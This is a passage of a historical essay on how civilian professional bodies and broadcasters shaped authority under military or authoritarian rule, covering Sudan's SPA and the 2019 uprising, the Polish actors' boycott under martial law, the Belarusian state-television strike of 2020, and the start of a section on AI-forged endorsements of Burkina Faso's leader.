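Sudanese civilians have helped bring down three military rulers since independence in 1956: General Ibrahim Abboud in 1964, Jaafar Nimeiri in 1985 and Omar al-Bashir in 2019. Each time, an alliance of professional bodies organised protests until part of the army changed sides. In 2019 the alliance was the Sudanese Professionals Association (SPA), which was not legally registered and kept most of its leaders' names secret. It drew hundreds of thousands of people to army headquarters in Khartoum, the capital, and five days later the generals arrested Bashir. The generals kept much of his power and took the rest in 2021.

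### The uprisings of 1964 and 1985

On 21 October 1964 police broke up a meeting in the University of Khartoum's student residences and shot dead a student, Ahmad al-Qurashi. In response, politically active professionals toured the city's wedding parties one night, looking for close colleagues who would sign a protest memorandum and join a procession two days later, according to the historian Willow Berridge, quoted by Guta (2023) in *Meditating the Revolution*. University teachers, lawyers, judges and doctors formed a front with students and farmers, and a general strike followed. Young (2020), in *Sudan Uprising*, writes that after a week of strikes and demonstrations some of the army's lower ranks joined in, and the regime quickly collapsed.

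In March 1985, price rises set off student protests against Nimeiri. Doctors, lawyers and the university's teachers formed the core of a new alliance. According to *The Sudanese Professionals Association and the Question of Organization and Leadership* (Abushouk, 2024), six professional bodies and three political parties signed a charter at dawn on 6 April, promising to bring down the regime by every means. As strikes spread, the defence minister announced that the army would stand with the people.

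The professionals did not keep power for long on either occasion. In February 1965 the traditional parties, which had far more voters, forced out the government led by the front, and officers seized power in 1969. After 1985 an elected government lasted until June 1989, when Bashir, then a brigadier, overthrew it with the backing of an Islamist party, the National Islamic Front.

### The purge and the shadow unions

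Bashir's government knew that professional bodies had helped bring down Abboud and Nimeiri. It dissolved the unions, set up loyal replacements, and dismissed thousands of public employees under a law that cited "the public interest". Berridge considers this assault the most important reason Bashir lasted so long. In Chile, Pinochet had stripped the professional colleges of their powers but let members elect new leaders, who soon turned against him. Sudanese doctors and lawyers who opposed Bashir's government, by contrast, had to build their own organisations.

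Sudanese professionals slowly organised independently of the government. A group of lawyers lost the bar association's 1997 election, which they blamed on fraud, and kept contesting later ones. Opposition journalists set up a network in 2008 to rival the official union. In 2012 about 200 professors at the University of Khartoum agreed to form an unofficial union, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Sudanese Professionals Association*. In 2016 doctors formed the Central Committee of Sudan Doctors, which led national strikes that October and November. These shadow unions had no legal powers, but the government did not choose their officers, so they had the autonomy that the official unions lacked.

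The SPA's founders disagree about when it began. Ahmed Abdullah al-Sheikh, the head of another unofficial doctors' union, dates it to a secret meeting at his clinic on 4 July 2012. Mohamed Nagi Alassam, a young doctor who became one of its spokesmen, dates it to 2016, when the central doctors' committee, the journalists' network and the democratic lawyers drafted a joint charter. HumAngle's *Sudanese Doctors Diagnosed Their Country And Prescribed A Revolution* explains that after the government cracked down on the doctors' committee, the committee concluded it needed a louder voice.

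The SPA announced its charter on 29 July 2018. By then it had eight member bodies, with schoolteachers, university teachers, vets, engineers and al-Sheikh's union joining the original three. The charter called for free trade unions and better pay, but not for Bashir to go.

Each member body sent two representatives to a council, which chose a small secretariat to do the daily work. The founders expected arrests, so they also created a shadow secretariat. Each secretariat member shared his files with a council colleague from the same profession, and only one officer knew who all the shadow members were. When the security service arrested four members of the secretariat during the uprising, the shadow members took over.

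### From the minimum wage to "just fall"

At a press conference in November 2018, the SPA called on the government to raise the minimum wage from 475 to 8,664 Sudanese pounds, an eighteenfold increase that suggests how far prices had outrun wages. One of the two speakers was Alassam. The other was Mohamed Yousif al-Mustafa, an anthropology professor who had been a state labour minister ten years earlier, according to The National's *How an illegal Sudanese union became the biggest threat to Omar Al Bashir*. On 17 December the SPA called on people to march to parliament on the 25th to demand the increase.

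Protests had already started without the SPA. People in the south-eastern town of Damazin had demonstrated over the cost of living on 13 December. On 19 December crowds in Atbara, a northern town where the price of bread had tripled overnight, burned down the ruling party's offices. The next day the SPA announced that its march would be about "ousting this regime". It changed the destination to the presidential palace and rewrote its memorandum to demand that Bashir resign in favour of a transitional government.

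The Arab Reform Initiative notes that few people had heard of the SPA at this point. Thousands came anyway, and the security forces used tear gas and live ammunition to disperse them. Khaleej Times reported that none of Sudan's roughly 100 political parties had tried to steer the protests, so the SPA had little competition. On 1 January 2019 it joined three opposition alliances in a Declaration of Freedom and Change, which called for Bashir's immediate departure and a four-year transitional government. The signatories became known as the Forces of Freedom and Change (FFC). Alassam read out the declaration in a video, and the authorities arrested him a few days later.

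The SPA adopted a demand that the crowds in Atbara had already made, and gave people in other towns a time and place to make it together. It told Sudanese people very little about Bashir that they had not learned in nearly thirty years of his rule, whereas the Filipino bishops in 1986 had told Catholics that an election was fraudulent.

### Thursdays at one o'clock

From January the SPA published a weekly schedule on its Facebook page. The main demonstrations were on Thursdays and always began at 1 p.m., which the SPA called "revolution time" in its statements. Because the page was public, security forces often reached the meeting points first. Protesters came alone or in small groups and mingled with shoppers. At exactly 1 p.m. a woman would ululate, which is a traditional expression of joy in Sudan, and everyone nearby would gather and start chanting.

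Like the pot-banging in Chile in 1986, the signal let people find out how many others had joined, and it meant nobody had to chant alone in front of the police. Guta notes that protesters, not the SPA, developed the signal.

On other days the SPA called for less risky forms of protest. On 5 February it asked residents to sit in at their nearest public square, and in March it asked them to fly the national flag from their houses and cars. It told those who could not march to cheer from their doorsteps, honk their car horns or bang on utensils. Its instructions for a strike in March let workers choose between staying at home, clocking in but doing no work, and just wearing a label in support. It also urged people to form neighbourhood resistance committees, which organised local protests and made many of their own decisions.

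Guta's study is the closest reading of what the SPA told its followers. She translated 86 public statements from the SPA's Facebook page, issued between 13 December 2018 and 6 April 2019 and totalling 29,872 words. She coded them line by line for recurring patterns, then sorted the patterns using the sociologist Alberto Melucci's account of how individuals come to see themselves as a group. Melucci argues that they need a shared understanding of their goals and methods, working relationships with one another, and emotional ties.

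Guta found that the SPA reduced many complaints to one goal, the fall of the regime, and took up slogans that ordinary protesters had coined or popularised, such as "Just fall" and "Freedom, peace and justice". Its statements set "the masses of our people" against "tyrant rulers" and "security mercenaries". From early on, the SPA called the movement a revolution, which distinguished its supporters from the politicians who had spent years seeking reform from within the regime. As the protests grew, it pressed people harder to choose a side. Guta concludes that the SPA mostly amplified what protesters were already calling for.

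Her method can show what the SPA offered people but not what they thought of it, because she did not analyse the readers' comments. She recommends further research with activists. She reports 14 shares for the statement of 17 December, before the first march, and 1,300 for one posted on 28 December, after the march. This suggests that the SPA gained much of its reputation from the turnout on 25 December. Only about 30% of Sudanese had internet access in 2020, so many others must have learned of the schedule from neighbours, leaflets or the resistance committees.

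### Doctors as strikers and witnesses

The central doctors' committee struck throughout the uprising. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Mohamed Nagi Alassam*, a short profile, calls this the longest doctors' strike in Sudan's history. Its figure of 207 days up to Bashir's fall cannot be right if the strike began with the protests, which started less than four months before he fell. Doctors also ran field hospitals. In January 2019 one of them, Babiker Abdel Hamid, was shot dead while treating injured protesters in the Burri district of Khartoum. After his funeral, colleagues began a sit-in outside his family's house, and large crowds joined them.

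Doctors could also report how many people the security forces had killed. By mid-February the government had admitted to 30 deaths, while the opposition parties had counted 51. The SPA's committees kept their own records of the dead and injured. *Doctors supporting a peaceful uprising* (Hashim, 2019) describes how Sudanese doctors in Britain passed casualty reports to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, whose researchers used the capture-recapture method to estimate the total.

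The method estimates total deaths by comparing incomplete lists. Suppose one list has 40 deaths and another has 30, with 20 names on both. The first list contains two-thirds of the names on the second, so it probably contains about two-thirds of all the deaths, and the total is near 60. The estimate will be too low if both lists rely on the same informants. Doctors who wanted Bashir gone had a motive to exaggerate, but names that appear on separate lists are harder to invent than a round number, and outsiders can check them.

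### Following leaders without names

Bashir called the SPA a "ghost battalion". In January 2019 the Sudanese political writer El Shafee Khidir Saeed estimated that more than 99% of the people in the streets did not know or care who its leaders were. He had no survey data, but nobody seems to have disputed the general point. Protesters nevertheless adopted the phrase "the SPA represents me".

One explanation is that people knew the professions even if they did not know the leaders. *Sowing the Seeds of Nonviolent Action in Sudan*, a United States Institute of Peace report based on interviews and group discussions with 42 informants, attributes the SPA's legitimacy to its independence from any political party and to the doctors and teachers it represented, who worked directly in their communities. HumAngle adds that Sudanese people have traditionally looked up to doctors and gone to them for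 advice. Someone who had never heard of Alassam probably knew a doctor or a schoolteacher, and may have known that such people had led the uprisings of 1964 and 1985.

The SPA also asked protesters for only limited trust. To join a march on Thursday, they had to believe that many others would come, but they did not need to know who had chosen the place. Each successful march was evidence that people would answer the next call. If the SPA had called a march that nobody wanted, people would have seen that the square was empty. A bishop's verdict on an election is often harder to check, so his listeners need to know more about him.

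Demonstrators interviewed in Khartoum in April 2019 for Africa Is Country's *The ghost battalion* gave similar reasons. Some praised the SPA's clarity and others its power to weaken the regime. A 29-year-old from Darfur, the western region where Bashir's forces had fought a brutal war, said the SPA represented him politically only in terms of "action, nothing more", because it was still too close to the centre of power. His answer shows that a person could follow the SPA's schedule without accepting its right to speak for him, but the article quotes too few people to show how common each view was.

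Secrecy protected the leaders from arrest and may also have made them more credible. The Arab Reform Initiative reports that most of them had belonged to political parties, including the Communists, the Baathists and the National Umma Party, one of the large traditional parties. If their names had been public, the government would have known whom to bribe and could have presented the SPA as a front for politicians whom many Sudanese distrusted.

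Some of the people behind the SPA were always publicly known. Abushouk lists eleven spokespeople, nine of them in Britain, France, Germany or the United States, where Bashir's police could not easily reach them. The spokespeople could answer journalists' questions and confirm that a statement was genuine. Alassam and al-Mustafa, who spoke from inside Sudan, ran a much greater risk, and Alassam's arrest gave people reason to think he was sincere. The Sudanese case therefore suggests that people will follow a call to protest without knowing who wrote it if they trust the kind of people behind it and have seen earlier calls succeed, but it does not show that they would follow a source with no people behind it.

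### Six days in April

The SPA called a march on army headquarters for 6 April, the anniversary of Nimeiri's fall. Three days before the march, it published a statement titled "Our Army: There is still hope", inviting everyone to join, including soldiers, unless they had chosen to serve the dictator. Guta cites an estimate of 800,000 marchers. They pushed through the security cordon and began a sit-in at the gates.

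On 7 April forces of the National Intelligence and Security Service attacked the protesters. According to Young, a navy captain had one of the gates opened so that protesters could take shelter, and told others to lie down while his men fired over them at the attackers. About a hundred soldiers came to the protesters' aid during these days, and at least two died.

On 9 April Bashir gave Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemeti, 48 hours to clear the sit-in. Hemeti commanded the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that had grown out of militias in Darfur. He later said he had refused and persuaded the army to take power. Young doubts that Hemeti persuaded the army and thinks most senior officers had already decided that Bashir must go. On 11 April the defence minister, Awad Ibn Auf, announced Bashir's arrest and the formation of a military council.

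Some of those officers had long been considering this. The intelligence chief, Salah Gosh, thought the regime could survive only without Bashir, and he had contacts in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, which had lost patience with the president. According to Young, Gosh told journalists in February 2019 that Bashir would not run for another term. Within hours Bashir said on television that he would. Gosh felt betrayed and began trying to win over the defence minister, the army's chief of staff and the head of the police.

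Medow (2022), in *The Spread of Non-Violent Action*, calls Bashir's removal a coup that followed months of pressure from a mass movement. The officers had their own reasons to remove him and might have done so later without a sit-in. But the crowd outside forced them to act that week by creating a fear that an intelligence chief's plot could not have created. Young reports that they feared junior soldiers would refuse to kill protesters on the scale Bashir wanted, and knew that some of the protesters were their own relatives.

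Strikes probably contributed less than in 1964 and 1985. The SPA had planned to build up to a general strike, but Bashir fell first. The opposition had also decided not to bring the economy to a halt, for fear of losing the support of people who were already struggling. After thirty years of purges, the railway workers and tenant farmers no longer had unions that could stop the country. The SPA made up for this weakness by gathering people outside the army headquarters, where what it could achieve depended on the soldiers inside.

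The SPA's followers directly influenced who replaced Bashir. The SPA denounced the new council's takeover as a coup against the revolution and asked people to stay where they were. They stayed, and Ibn Auf resigned after a day. Gosh, who had hoped to become president, resigned too. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan became head of the council, with Hemeti as his deputy.

### The massacre and the deal

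On 13 April the SPA published the names of its delegates for talks with the council. Its slogan had been "no negotiation", and Alassam says none of the delegates, himself included, had known of the decision. The SPA also withdrew a promise to announce a civilian government from the sit-in. The Arab Reform Initiative reports that these reversals damaged the SPA's credibility with young protesters. These protesters had followed anonymous leaders to demonstrations they wanted to attend anyway, but now they had to trust leaders they had never elected to judge how much power to leave with the generals.

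The talks stalled over who would control a new ruling council. On 28 and 29 May the FFC held the general strike that the opposition had been preparing. Young found that the strike had wide support but caused little disruption. Water and petrol supplies continued, the airport stayed open, and the generals made no concessions.

At five in the morning on 3 June the RSF attacked the sit-in with help from the police and other security forces. They shot and beat protesters, raped women and burned the tents. Estimates of the dead range from 108 to more than 150. In April soldiers had opened the gates of the headquarters to people under attack, but this time the gates stayed closed. The protesters had the same leaders and discipline as before, which suggests that the April sit-in had depended heavily on the soldiers' choices.

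The next day Burhan cancelled everything the two sides had agreed and promised elections within nine months, but he soon had to return to the talks. The generals had lost support at home and abroad because of the massacre, and Young writes that the strikes that followed showed they could not rule alone. The African Union suspended Sudan, and the United States pressed the council's Saudi and Emirati backers. The council had shut down the internet after the massacre, so the SPA could not rely on Facebook. The resistance committees still brought out enormous crowds on 30 June, using the local networks they had built during the winter.

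Under a deal signed on 17 July, a council of five officers, five civilians and an eleventh member acceptable to both sides would govern for 39 months. A general would chair it for the first 21 months and a civilian for the remaining 18. Abdalla Hamdok, an economist whom the SPA had nominated, became prime minister. The generals kept the defence and interior ministries, and the RSF remained intact under Hemeti. For the SPA, the deal fell far short of a fully civilian government. A young activist told Africa Is a Country that the SPA had joined the camp of "political calculation".

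### A fight over a password

The founders had run the SPA largely on personal trust, and once Bashir was gone they no longer agreed on a goal. Some worked with Hamdok's government, while others, close to the Communist Party, thought the government had conceded too much to the army. The SPA's constitution made matters worse by giving a small body as many council seats as the central doctors' committee. Alassam complained that new bodies had multiplied after the revolution and that it had become very hard to tell real unions from those set up to gain votes.

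In May 2020 the radical wing won the election for a new secretariat. Six of the 18 member bodies, including the doctors' committee and the democratic lawyers, refused to recognise the result. Their opponents accused them of plotting against the SPA. The new leaders were then locked out of the Facebook page, which had more than a million followers. They recovered it in July, threatened legal action against the people they blamed, and suspended five of the member bodies. They also took the SPA out of the FFC.

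Both sides wanted the page because people had learned to follow it without asking who wrote the posts. During the uprising, this had allowed an understudy to replace an arrested leader without any loss of authority. In 2020, it allowed whichever faction held the password to speak as the organisation that had brought down Bashir. Followers who did not know the leaders had little way of judging which faction had the better claim.

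On 25 October 2021 Burhan, with Hemeti's support, overthrew the civilian half of the government. Alassam writes in the Arab Reform Initiative's *On the Experience of the Sudanese Professional Association* that professional bodies have since played a marginal part, supporting the resistance committees. Strikes continued in various sectors, but the unions did not manage to act together as they had in 2019.

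In April 2023 the army and the RSF went to war. Abushouk argues that party quarrels within the FFC, and the response of the old regime's supporters, prepared the way for both the coup and the war. The quarrels made it easier for Burhan to claim that the civilians could not govern, but they do not explain why the army and the RSF fought each other. Young had noted in 2020 that army officers resented the RSF's better pay and equipment, and the power-sharing agreement had done little to bring Hemeti's men under the army's control.

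## Poland after 1981 and Belarus in 2020: broadcasters refuse and are replaced

A government that owns a television station can replace its presenters. Poland's military rulers did this when they imposed martial law in December 1981, and most of the country's leading actors then refused to appear on television for about a year. In Belarus, about 300 employees of state television and radio went on strike in August 2020 after a presidential election they considered rigged, and President Alexander Lukashenko asked Russia for replacements. Both governments kept their programmes on air and stayed in power.

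### Newsreaders in uniform

The Party had worried about its broadcasters since the strikes of 1980. Ruciński (2013), in *Instytucje medialne w okresie stanu wojennego*, puts support for Solidarity among television staff at 60–70%. In July 1981 the Party put a hardliner, Władysław Loranc, in charge of radio and television. Majchrzak and Pleskot (2025), in *Polskie Radio i Telewizja Polska w okresie legalnej działalności NSZZ ‘Solidarność’ 1980–1981*, quote his view that journalists should think less about credibility, which they could win back from one day to the next, than about authority.

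Loranc had some reason for confidence. That autumn, radio and television blamed Solidarity for the country's disorder, and the broadcaster's own polling centre found that support for the union fell from 74% in September to 58% in late November. Majchrzak and Pleskot take this as a sign that the campaign partly worked. They may be right, but the economy was also getting worse, and some people may have become less frank with a state pollster as tension rose.

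On the night of 12 December soldiers and security officers occupied the radio and television buildings. They closed the second television channel and took entertainment off the first. The only regular programme left was the evening news, whose presenters now wore army officers' uniforms. In *Stan wojenny w telewizji*, Halina Marszałek, a viewer from eastern Poland, remembers General Jaruzelski's speech running all day, with a tune or the national anthem between repeats.

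According to Piepiórka's *Nie tylko Teleranek*, a study of what Polish television showed under martial law, the rulers wanted a solemn mood, perhaps even a frightened one. Putting newsreaders in uniform could help create that mood, but it could not make the news more believable to people who doubted it, because the uniform reminded them that the newsreader was under orders.

### Vetting the staff

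Panels of Party officials, army officers and interior ministry staff then vetted the broadcaster's employees. Ruciński reports that the panels interviewed 6,200 of the 9,550 employees in the first days of martial law and used the interviews to press journalists to cooperate with the security service. They dismissed 513 people, with the largest numbers at regional stations such as Gdańsk and Wrocław, where support for Solidarity had been strong. Employees who passed received a permit to cross the army cordon around the building.

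The dismissals affected only about 5% of the staff, and about 90% of journalists and presenters stayed. Some well-known journalists resigned in protest, but most Solidarity sympathisers must have kept working if Ruciński's estimate of the movement's support is right. The government needed a few people willing to read the news and colleagues frightened enough to help them, rather than a new workforce.

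In the press, the panels concentrated on the people who decided what to print. Of the 302 people they dismissed, 195 were chief editors, deputy editors or editorial secretaries. The authorities also dissolved the journalists' association and gave its property to a loyal successor, much as Bashir later replaced Sudan's unions.

### The actors' boycott

Actors were harder to replace than newsreaders, because viewers wanted to see those particular people. In *Actors' boycott*, a 1989 recording, KOR co-founder Jan Józef Lipski insists that the boycott began spontaneously, when actors saw what television was broadcasting and thought it would be disgusting to appear alongside it. Solidarity members in theatre and film then issued rules, which Grey (2017) quotes in *Trójmiejskie życie kulturalne w stanie wojennym i… „powojennym*. Under these rules, anyone who performed or made programmes for radio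 or television, or took part in official celebrations, counted as a collaborator. Actors could still work in theatres, which began to reopen in January 1982.

The actors' boycott attracted more attention than the journalists' refusal to work. Lipski explains that viewers notice for themselves when a familiar actor disappears, and usually guess the reason, but somebody has to tell them that a journalist has fallen silent. Each viewer could also assume that millions of others had noticed, so the actors created common knowledge without making a statement.

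Theatre audiences enforced the boycott. When the popular screen actor Stanisław Mikulski tried to speak his lines in a Warsaw play, people coughed until nobody could hear him. Another audience whistled at Janusz Kłosiński because he had appeared on the television news. In Gdańsk, crowds stood and cheered actors who had joined the boycott. "They never loved us as they did then," the actress Elżbieta Goetel told Grey.

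Polish actors had not been political authorities before, but in *Media boycott* Lipski recalls learning in prison that they had become the most respected people in Warsaw among those with any sympathy for the opposition. They had given up most of their income, and some worked as waiters, plumbers or taxi drivers, so people had good reason to think they were sincere.

However, the actors did not all sacrifice equally, or always voluntarily. The culture ministry accused the boycotters of blackmailing colleagues who ignored the boycott, and the coughing suggests that actors had reason to fear for their careers if they went back. Others had little to give up. In *Niektórzy po stanie wojennym mieli pretensje do Ignacego Gogolewskiego*, Włodzimierz Wiszniewski (2012) describes a group of Lublin actors who performed in a television play during the boycott. When someone asked one of them, Piotr Wysocki,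 how he could act on television when nobody else would, he replied that he had not acted on television for twenty years himself and that this was his first chance.

Government television also repeated old Polish films and plays from its archive, so an actor who was still refusing to appear could seem to have returned. Lipski says that some underground journalists saw these repeats and denounced the actors in them as collaborators.

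### What replaced them on the screen

Piepiórka counted the films and series in the published television schedules. In November 1981, half were Western and 23% came from the socialist bloc. Over the whole of martial law, which lasted until July 1983, the Western share fell to 20% and the socialist share rose to 48%. The Polish share barely changed, from 27% before to 28% during, but fewer of the Polish titles were new because of the boycott.

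The boycott was only one cause of the shift towards socialist films. Television also lacked the dollars to buy Western films, which was the reason officials gave publicly. In closed meetings, they didn't mention money and praised the change on ideological grounds. Western films still outnumbered socialist ones in December and January, after the boycott had started, so the absence of actors cannot explain the timing of the shift.

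Viewers disliked the result, and in May 1982 Loranc asked them in print to be understanding. That month television showed the American film *Easy Rider*, which the censors had banned twice. The station apparently showed it because it had already paid for the film and needed something people would watch. By the end of the year the Party had moved Loranc to another post. His successor accepted, as Loranc had not, that propaganda would reach people only if they also found something to enjoy.

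### How the boycott ended

In October 1982 Deputy Prime Minister Rakowski met a group of prominent actors and warned them that the government was losing patience. In early December the government dissolved the actors' union, took over three Warsaw theatres and dismissed the head of one of them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Jaruzelski drops the curtain on Polish actors' union* reported that many Poles had doubts about the actors' boycott by then, but that even some critics of the boycott thought the punishment harsh.

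Actors were also short of money. In a December appeal reprinted in the Encyklopedia Solidarności, Warsaw actors asked workers to support the boycott by filling the good theatres and staying away from propaganda films. Later that month the leading actors gave in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Polish actors end boycott of state radio and TV* reports that they offered in a leaflet to resume work from 24 December, while keeping the right to choose their roles. Cardinal Glemp had encouraged them to return, and Lipski found it comical that Glemp thought Poles traditionally spent Christmas in front of a television.

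The organised boycott therefore lasted just over a year. Actors drifted back during 1983, mostly because they needed the work. Grey dates the symbolic end to 26 September, when television showed Eugene O'Neill's *Desire Under the Elms* with several of the best-known boycotters. Her figure of 320 days fits neither date. A few actors, including Tadeusz Łomnicki, stayed away until 1989.

### Walking during the news

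Viewers could also boycott the news, but their neighbours couldn't see them turn off the television. On 5 February 1982, the people of Świdnik, an industrial town near Lublin, made their boycott visible by walking along the main street with their families during the evening news, according to Miejski Ośrodek Kultury w Świdniku's *37. rocznica Świdnickich Spacerów* (2019). Some put their switched-on television sets in the window, and many lit candles on the sill.

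The authorities could not easily call a walk a riot, and even people who stayed at home could take part by putting their television sets in the window. The walkers in Świdnik could also see how many others had joined them, whereas in 1979 Polish television had avoided wide shots of the crowds around John Paul II.

The walks did not give people another source of news, and the opposition had no legal station like the Philippine Church's Radio Veritas. From April 1982 the underground station Radio Solidarity broadcast for a few minutes at a time from small transmitters, but the security service soon began jamming it.

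### The strike at Belteleradio

Lukashenko had ruled Belarus since 1994 and claimed 80% of the vote in the election of 9 August 2020. Hundreds of thousands of people protested against the result over the following days. Karmanau (2020), in *Strike at Belarus’ state TV erodes government control*, reports that police arrested nearly 7,000 people and that at least three protesters died. State television used footage of the crackdown to blame the protesters and warn others to stay at home.

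Several presenters resigned that week. Andrey Makayonak of the breakfast programme *Good Morning Belarus* was among the staff who left, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' interview *Belarusian photographer Tatsiana Tkachova quit her state-owned newspaper* (2020). On Monday 17 August about 100 camera operators, directors and former employees gathered outside the Minsk headquarters of Belteleradio, the state broadcaster. They demanded that the authorities annul the election, release political prisoners and end censorship. The main channel, Belarus 1, repeated Sunday's news for at least two hours, according to The Moscow Times' *Belarus State TV Workers Join Anti-Lukashenko Strike* (2020). Radio Stolitsa, one of Belteleradio's stations, broadcast only music, sport and the weather.

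On the first day, about 55 of Belteleradio's 1,500 employees had signed a petition with the strikers' demands. The number on strike later reached about 300, a fifth of the staff. After the police violence, many of them could no longer think of their own work as harmless. Vyachaslau Lamanosau, a director with 24 years at the station, told the independent channel Belsat that colleagues who made programmes about religion or children used to think politics was the newsroom's business. He had made programmes about the police and filmed the interior minister. On 11 August, police stopped him on his bicycle, found a photograph on his phone of his vote for the opposition candidate, and beat him.

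The broadcaster's chairman, Ivan Eismont, urged unhappy employees to resign instead of striking. Natallya Kachanava, the speaker of the upper house of parliament, came to the building and told them that everyone was replaceable. An employee whom Belsat calls Hanna said that writers could be replaced in time, but that the country had few video and lighting engineers as good as those at the station. A walkout by them "would really mean something", she said. By her account, nearly all the engineers in television news did walk out.

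Eismont also promised the strikers that television would show the Minsk detention centre where police had abused protesters. A make-up artist who had heard the promise said the next day's news was the same as before.

### Russians in the control room

On 21 August Lukashenko said he had asked Russia for two or three groups of journalists, six or nine people, "just in case". He added that half the strikers had already come back and that he would not take back anyone who left from then on. The Kremlin-funded Russian network RT denied that any of its staff were working for Belarusian television.

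Unnamed Belteleradio employees, however, described at least two RT teams to the Russian news site RBC, according to The Moscow Times' summary of its report, *Belarus TV Staffs Up With Kremlin-Funded Journalists* (2020). One employee said the Russians included an IT specialist, four technicians and the correspondent Konstantin Pridybaylo, who had once worked at the station. Pridybaylo said he only came to drink tea and coffee with friends. By 27 August, Belteleradio's news division was also using RT's material.

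Most accounts of the newcomers came from strikers who had not met them, so the stories of planeloads of Russians and huge salaries are doubtful. But the evidence from inside the station matches Lukashenko's statement that the groups were small. The newcomers were most useful in the technical jobs that Hanna had expected to be very hard to fill.

Former staff thought the programmes became harsher. A radio journalist told Nevedomskaya and Ostapchuk (2020), in *Belarus*, that "the rhetoric has changed" since the Russians arrived and that reports on peaceful protesters had become even more negative. She said this surprised even colleagues used to censorship. She had just resigned in protest and was comparing programmes from memory, so her judgment is weaker evidence than a count of broadcasts. She linked the change to the Russians' arrival, but the earlier departure of the employees most likely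 to resist a harsher line could also explain it.

RBC's sources put resignations at around 100, or about 7% of the staff. As in Poland, mostly the same people made the programmes as before. Some who stayed sympathised with the strikers but had loans, children to raise alone or serious illnesses. At the state newspaper Zviazda, managers threatened to dismiss those who had signed a strike statement. Five journalists left and about 60 employees stayed, according to the photographer Tatsiana Tkachova. On 20 August a former information minister became the paper's chief editor.

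The government later punished some of those who had left. Reporters Without Borders' *Belarus media purge now reaching into propaganda apparatus* lists Kseniya Lutskina, Dzmitry Luksha and Dzmitry Semchanka as former state media employees who were in prison in August 2023 after going freelance or working for independent outlets. Olga Gladka, a manager who had changed jobs just before the protests, received three years of house arrest.

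These punishments made it much more dangerous for the remaining employees to resign, but the government still did not trust them. Managers at the state broadcaster in Homiel purged staff in November 2022 and May 2023, one of those times because a story had cited a banned source. In August 2023 the dean of journalism at the state university said that state media really needed new staff.

### What surveys can show about trust

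Lukashenko's new crews broadcast to a sceptical audience. King's College London's *Research shows citizens are turning off and tuning out president* (2020) reports that researchers from the college and the firm Sociolytics found fewer than a third of respondents regularly watched any of the four state television channels. Three-quarters looked for news on social media at least several times a week. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Registrations under law on mass media by media and ownership type* (2022) cites a March 2021 report by the Berlin institute ZOiS, in which only 10% of respondents used state media as their main source. More than 65% distrusted the mass media in Belarus, though that question did not single out state media.

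These surveys all followed the election, so they cannot measure how much trust the station lost by replacing its staff. Some of the distrust probably predated the election, since readers with sick relatives would have noticed how state media covered the coronavirus. A former journalist at a state newspaper told Nevedomskaya and Ostapchuk that state media had at first ignored the virus and then reported only good news about it.

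By 2023 state media seemed to be doing somewhat better. Media IQ's *Belarusian media consumption trends in 2023* cites an unpublished study in which 37–38% of people used state media each week and trust in them rose from 31% to 35% during the year. The weekly audience is not comparable with the 10% from 2021, because many people who watch state television each week would name something else as their main source. The rise in trust may also be due to chance, since a four-point gap is within normal sampling error if the study questioned about 800 people each time.

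The best-documented polls are those of Chatham House, a British research institute. For *Belarusians’ media consumption and attitude towards reforms* (2023), it surveyed 813 people online in January and February 2023 and weighted the answers to match the urban population by sex, age, education and size of town. The poll left out villagers and the roughly 15% of Belarusians who did not use the internet, many of whom probably relied on television, so it likely understates the reach of state media.

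Fear, by contrast, inflates reported trust in state media. Belarus prohibits independent surveys, as the news agency Pozirk notes, and respondents cannot be certain who will see their answers. Suppose that 20% of people trust state media. If 14% of the rest claim to trust it out of fear, a survey will show about 31% trust. If 19% do, it will show about 35%. Greater fear alone could therefore produce the whole increase that Media IQ reports.

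The same reasoning makes reported distrust more convincing, since nobody needs to pretend to distrust state television. Some respondents were clearly willing to answer frankly. Chatham House's *Belarusians' views on the political crisis* (2021), a poll of 937 people that April, found that the opposition politician Viktar Babaryka was the most popular presidential candidate, ahead of Lukashenko, and that more than half the respondents mistrusted state bodies.

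That autumn, bne IntelliNews' *Chatham House survey drills into Belarusian attitudes to domestic politics* (2021) reported an opposition editor's reading of a later poll. He noted that many people had moved from opposing the authorities to being undecided after the government destroyed most independent media. Some may have become afraid to answer, while others may have heard less criticism or lost hope. A survey cannot separate these groups by repeating the question, and it cannot count opponents who have gone abroad or decline to take part.

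The surveys are better evidence that Belarusians had split into separate audiences. Chatham House's *Belarusians live in an increasingly divided country* (2021) found that supporters of the protests mostly used independent or foreign media, while Lukashenko's supporters often relied on Belarusian and Russian state media. Both groups believed an absolute majority of the country agreed with them. The government's supporters were wrong, and supporters of the protests overestimated how many people agreed with them. State television may have helped keep Lukashenko's supporters from learning they were a minority, though it had not persuaded the country.

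### The police and the audience

Lukashenko's survival depended more directly on the police than on viewers. Surveys of the public cannot show whether officers thought he had a right to rule. In April 2021 civilian respondents viewed the army a little more favourably than other state bodies, but their answers do not show what soldiers thought of Lukashenko.

Most Belarusians distrusted state television, but some officers may have been among the minority who relied on it. If so, it could still have reassured people whose obedience Lukashenko needed. The strike also threatened him because repeats on the main channel showed every official that part of the state had stopped working for him. New programmes removed that sign, even if viewers did not believe them. Hanna thought management was filling airtime partly to show the remaining staff that nobody was irreplaceable.

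A longer strike, though, would probably not have turned the police against Lukashenko. Factory workers, medical staff and actors also stopped work that week, and the police kept obeying him. In Poland, viewers complained about television throughout martial law, while the army stayed obedient.

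## Burkina Faso since 2022: forged endorsements of a military ruler

Supporters of Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who seized power in the West African country of Burkina Faso in September 2022, have used AI to make videos in which Beyoncé, the singer R. Kelly and Pope Leo XIV appear to praise him. Such a video is a synthetic endorsement, meaning praise or condemnation made with AI and attributed to a real person who never gave it, or to an invented one. With these videos, Traoré's supporters don't need to find people willing to speak for him, as Lukashenko did even after he brought in Russian crews to keep his television station running.

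Traoré has little else to support his claim to rule. He promised to restore security within months, but nearly four years later groups affiliated to al-Qaeda and Islamic State controlled large parts of the country, according to Modern Ghana's *Burkina Faso junta quashes dissent in new crackdown*. His government has dissolved every political party and the electoral commission, and CPJ notes that in 2026 he told people to "forget" about democracy. He presents himself as the heir of Thomas Sankara, the anti-imperialist officer who led the country from 1983 until his murder in 1987. Like Sankara, he has defied France, the former colonial power. In January 2023 he gave French special forces a month to leave, and he then moved closer to Russia.

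### Songs and speeches

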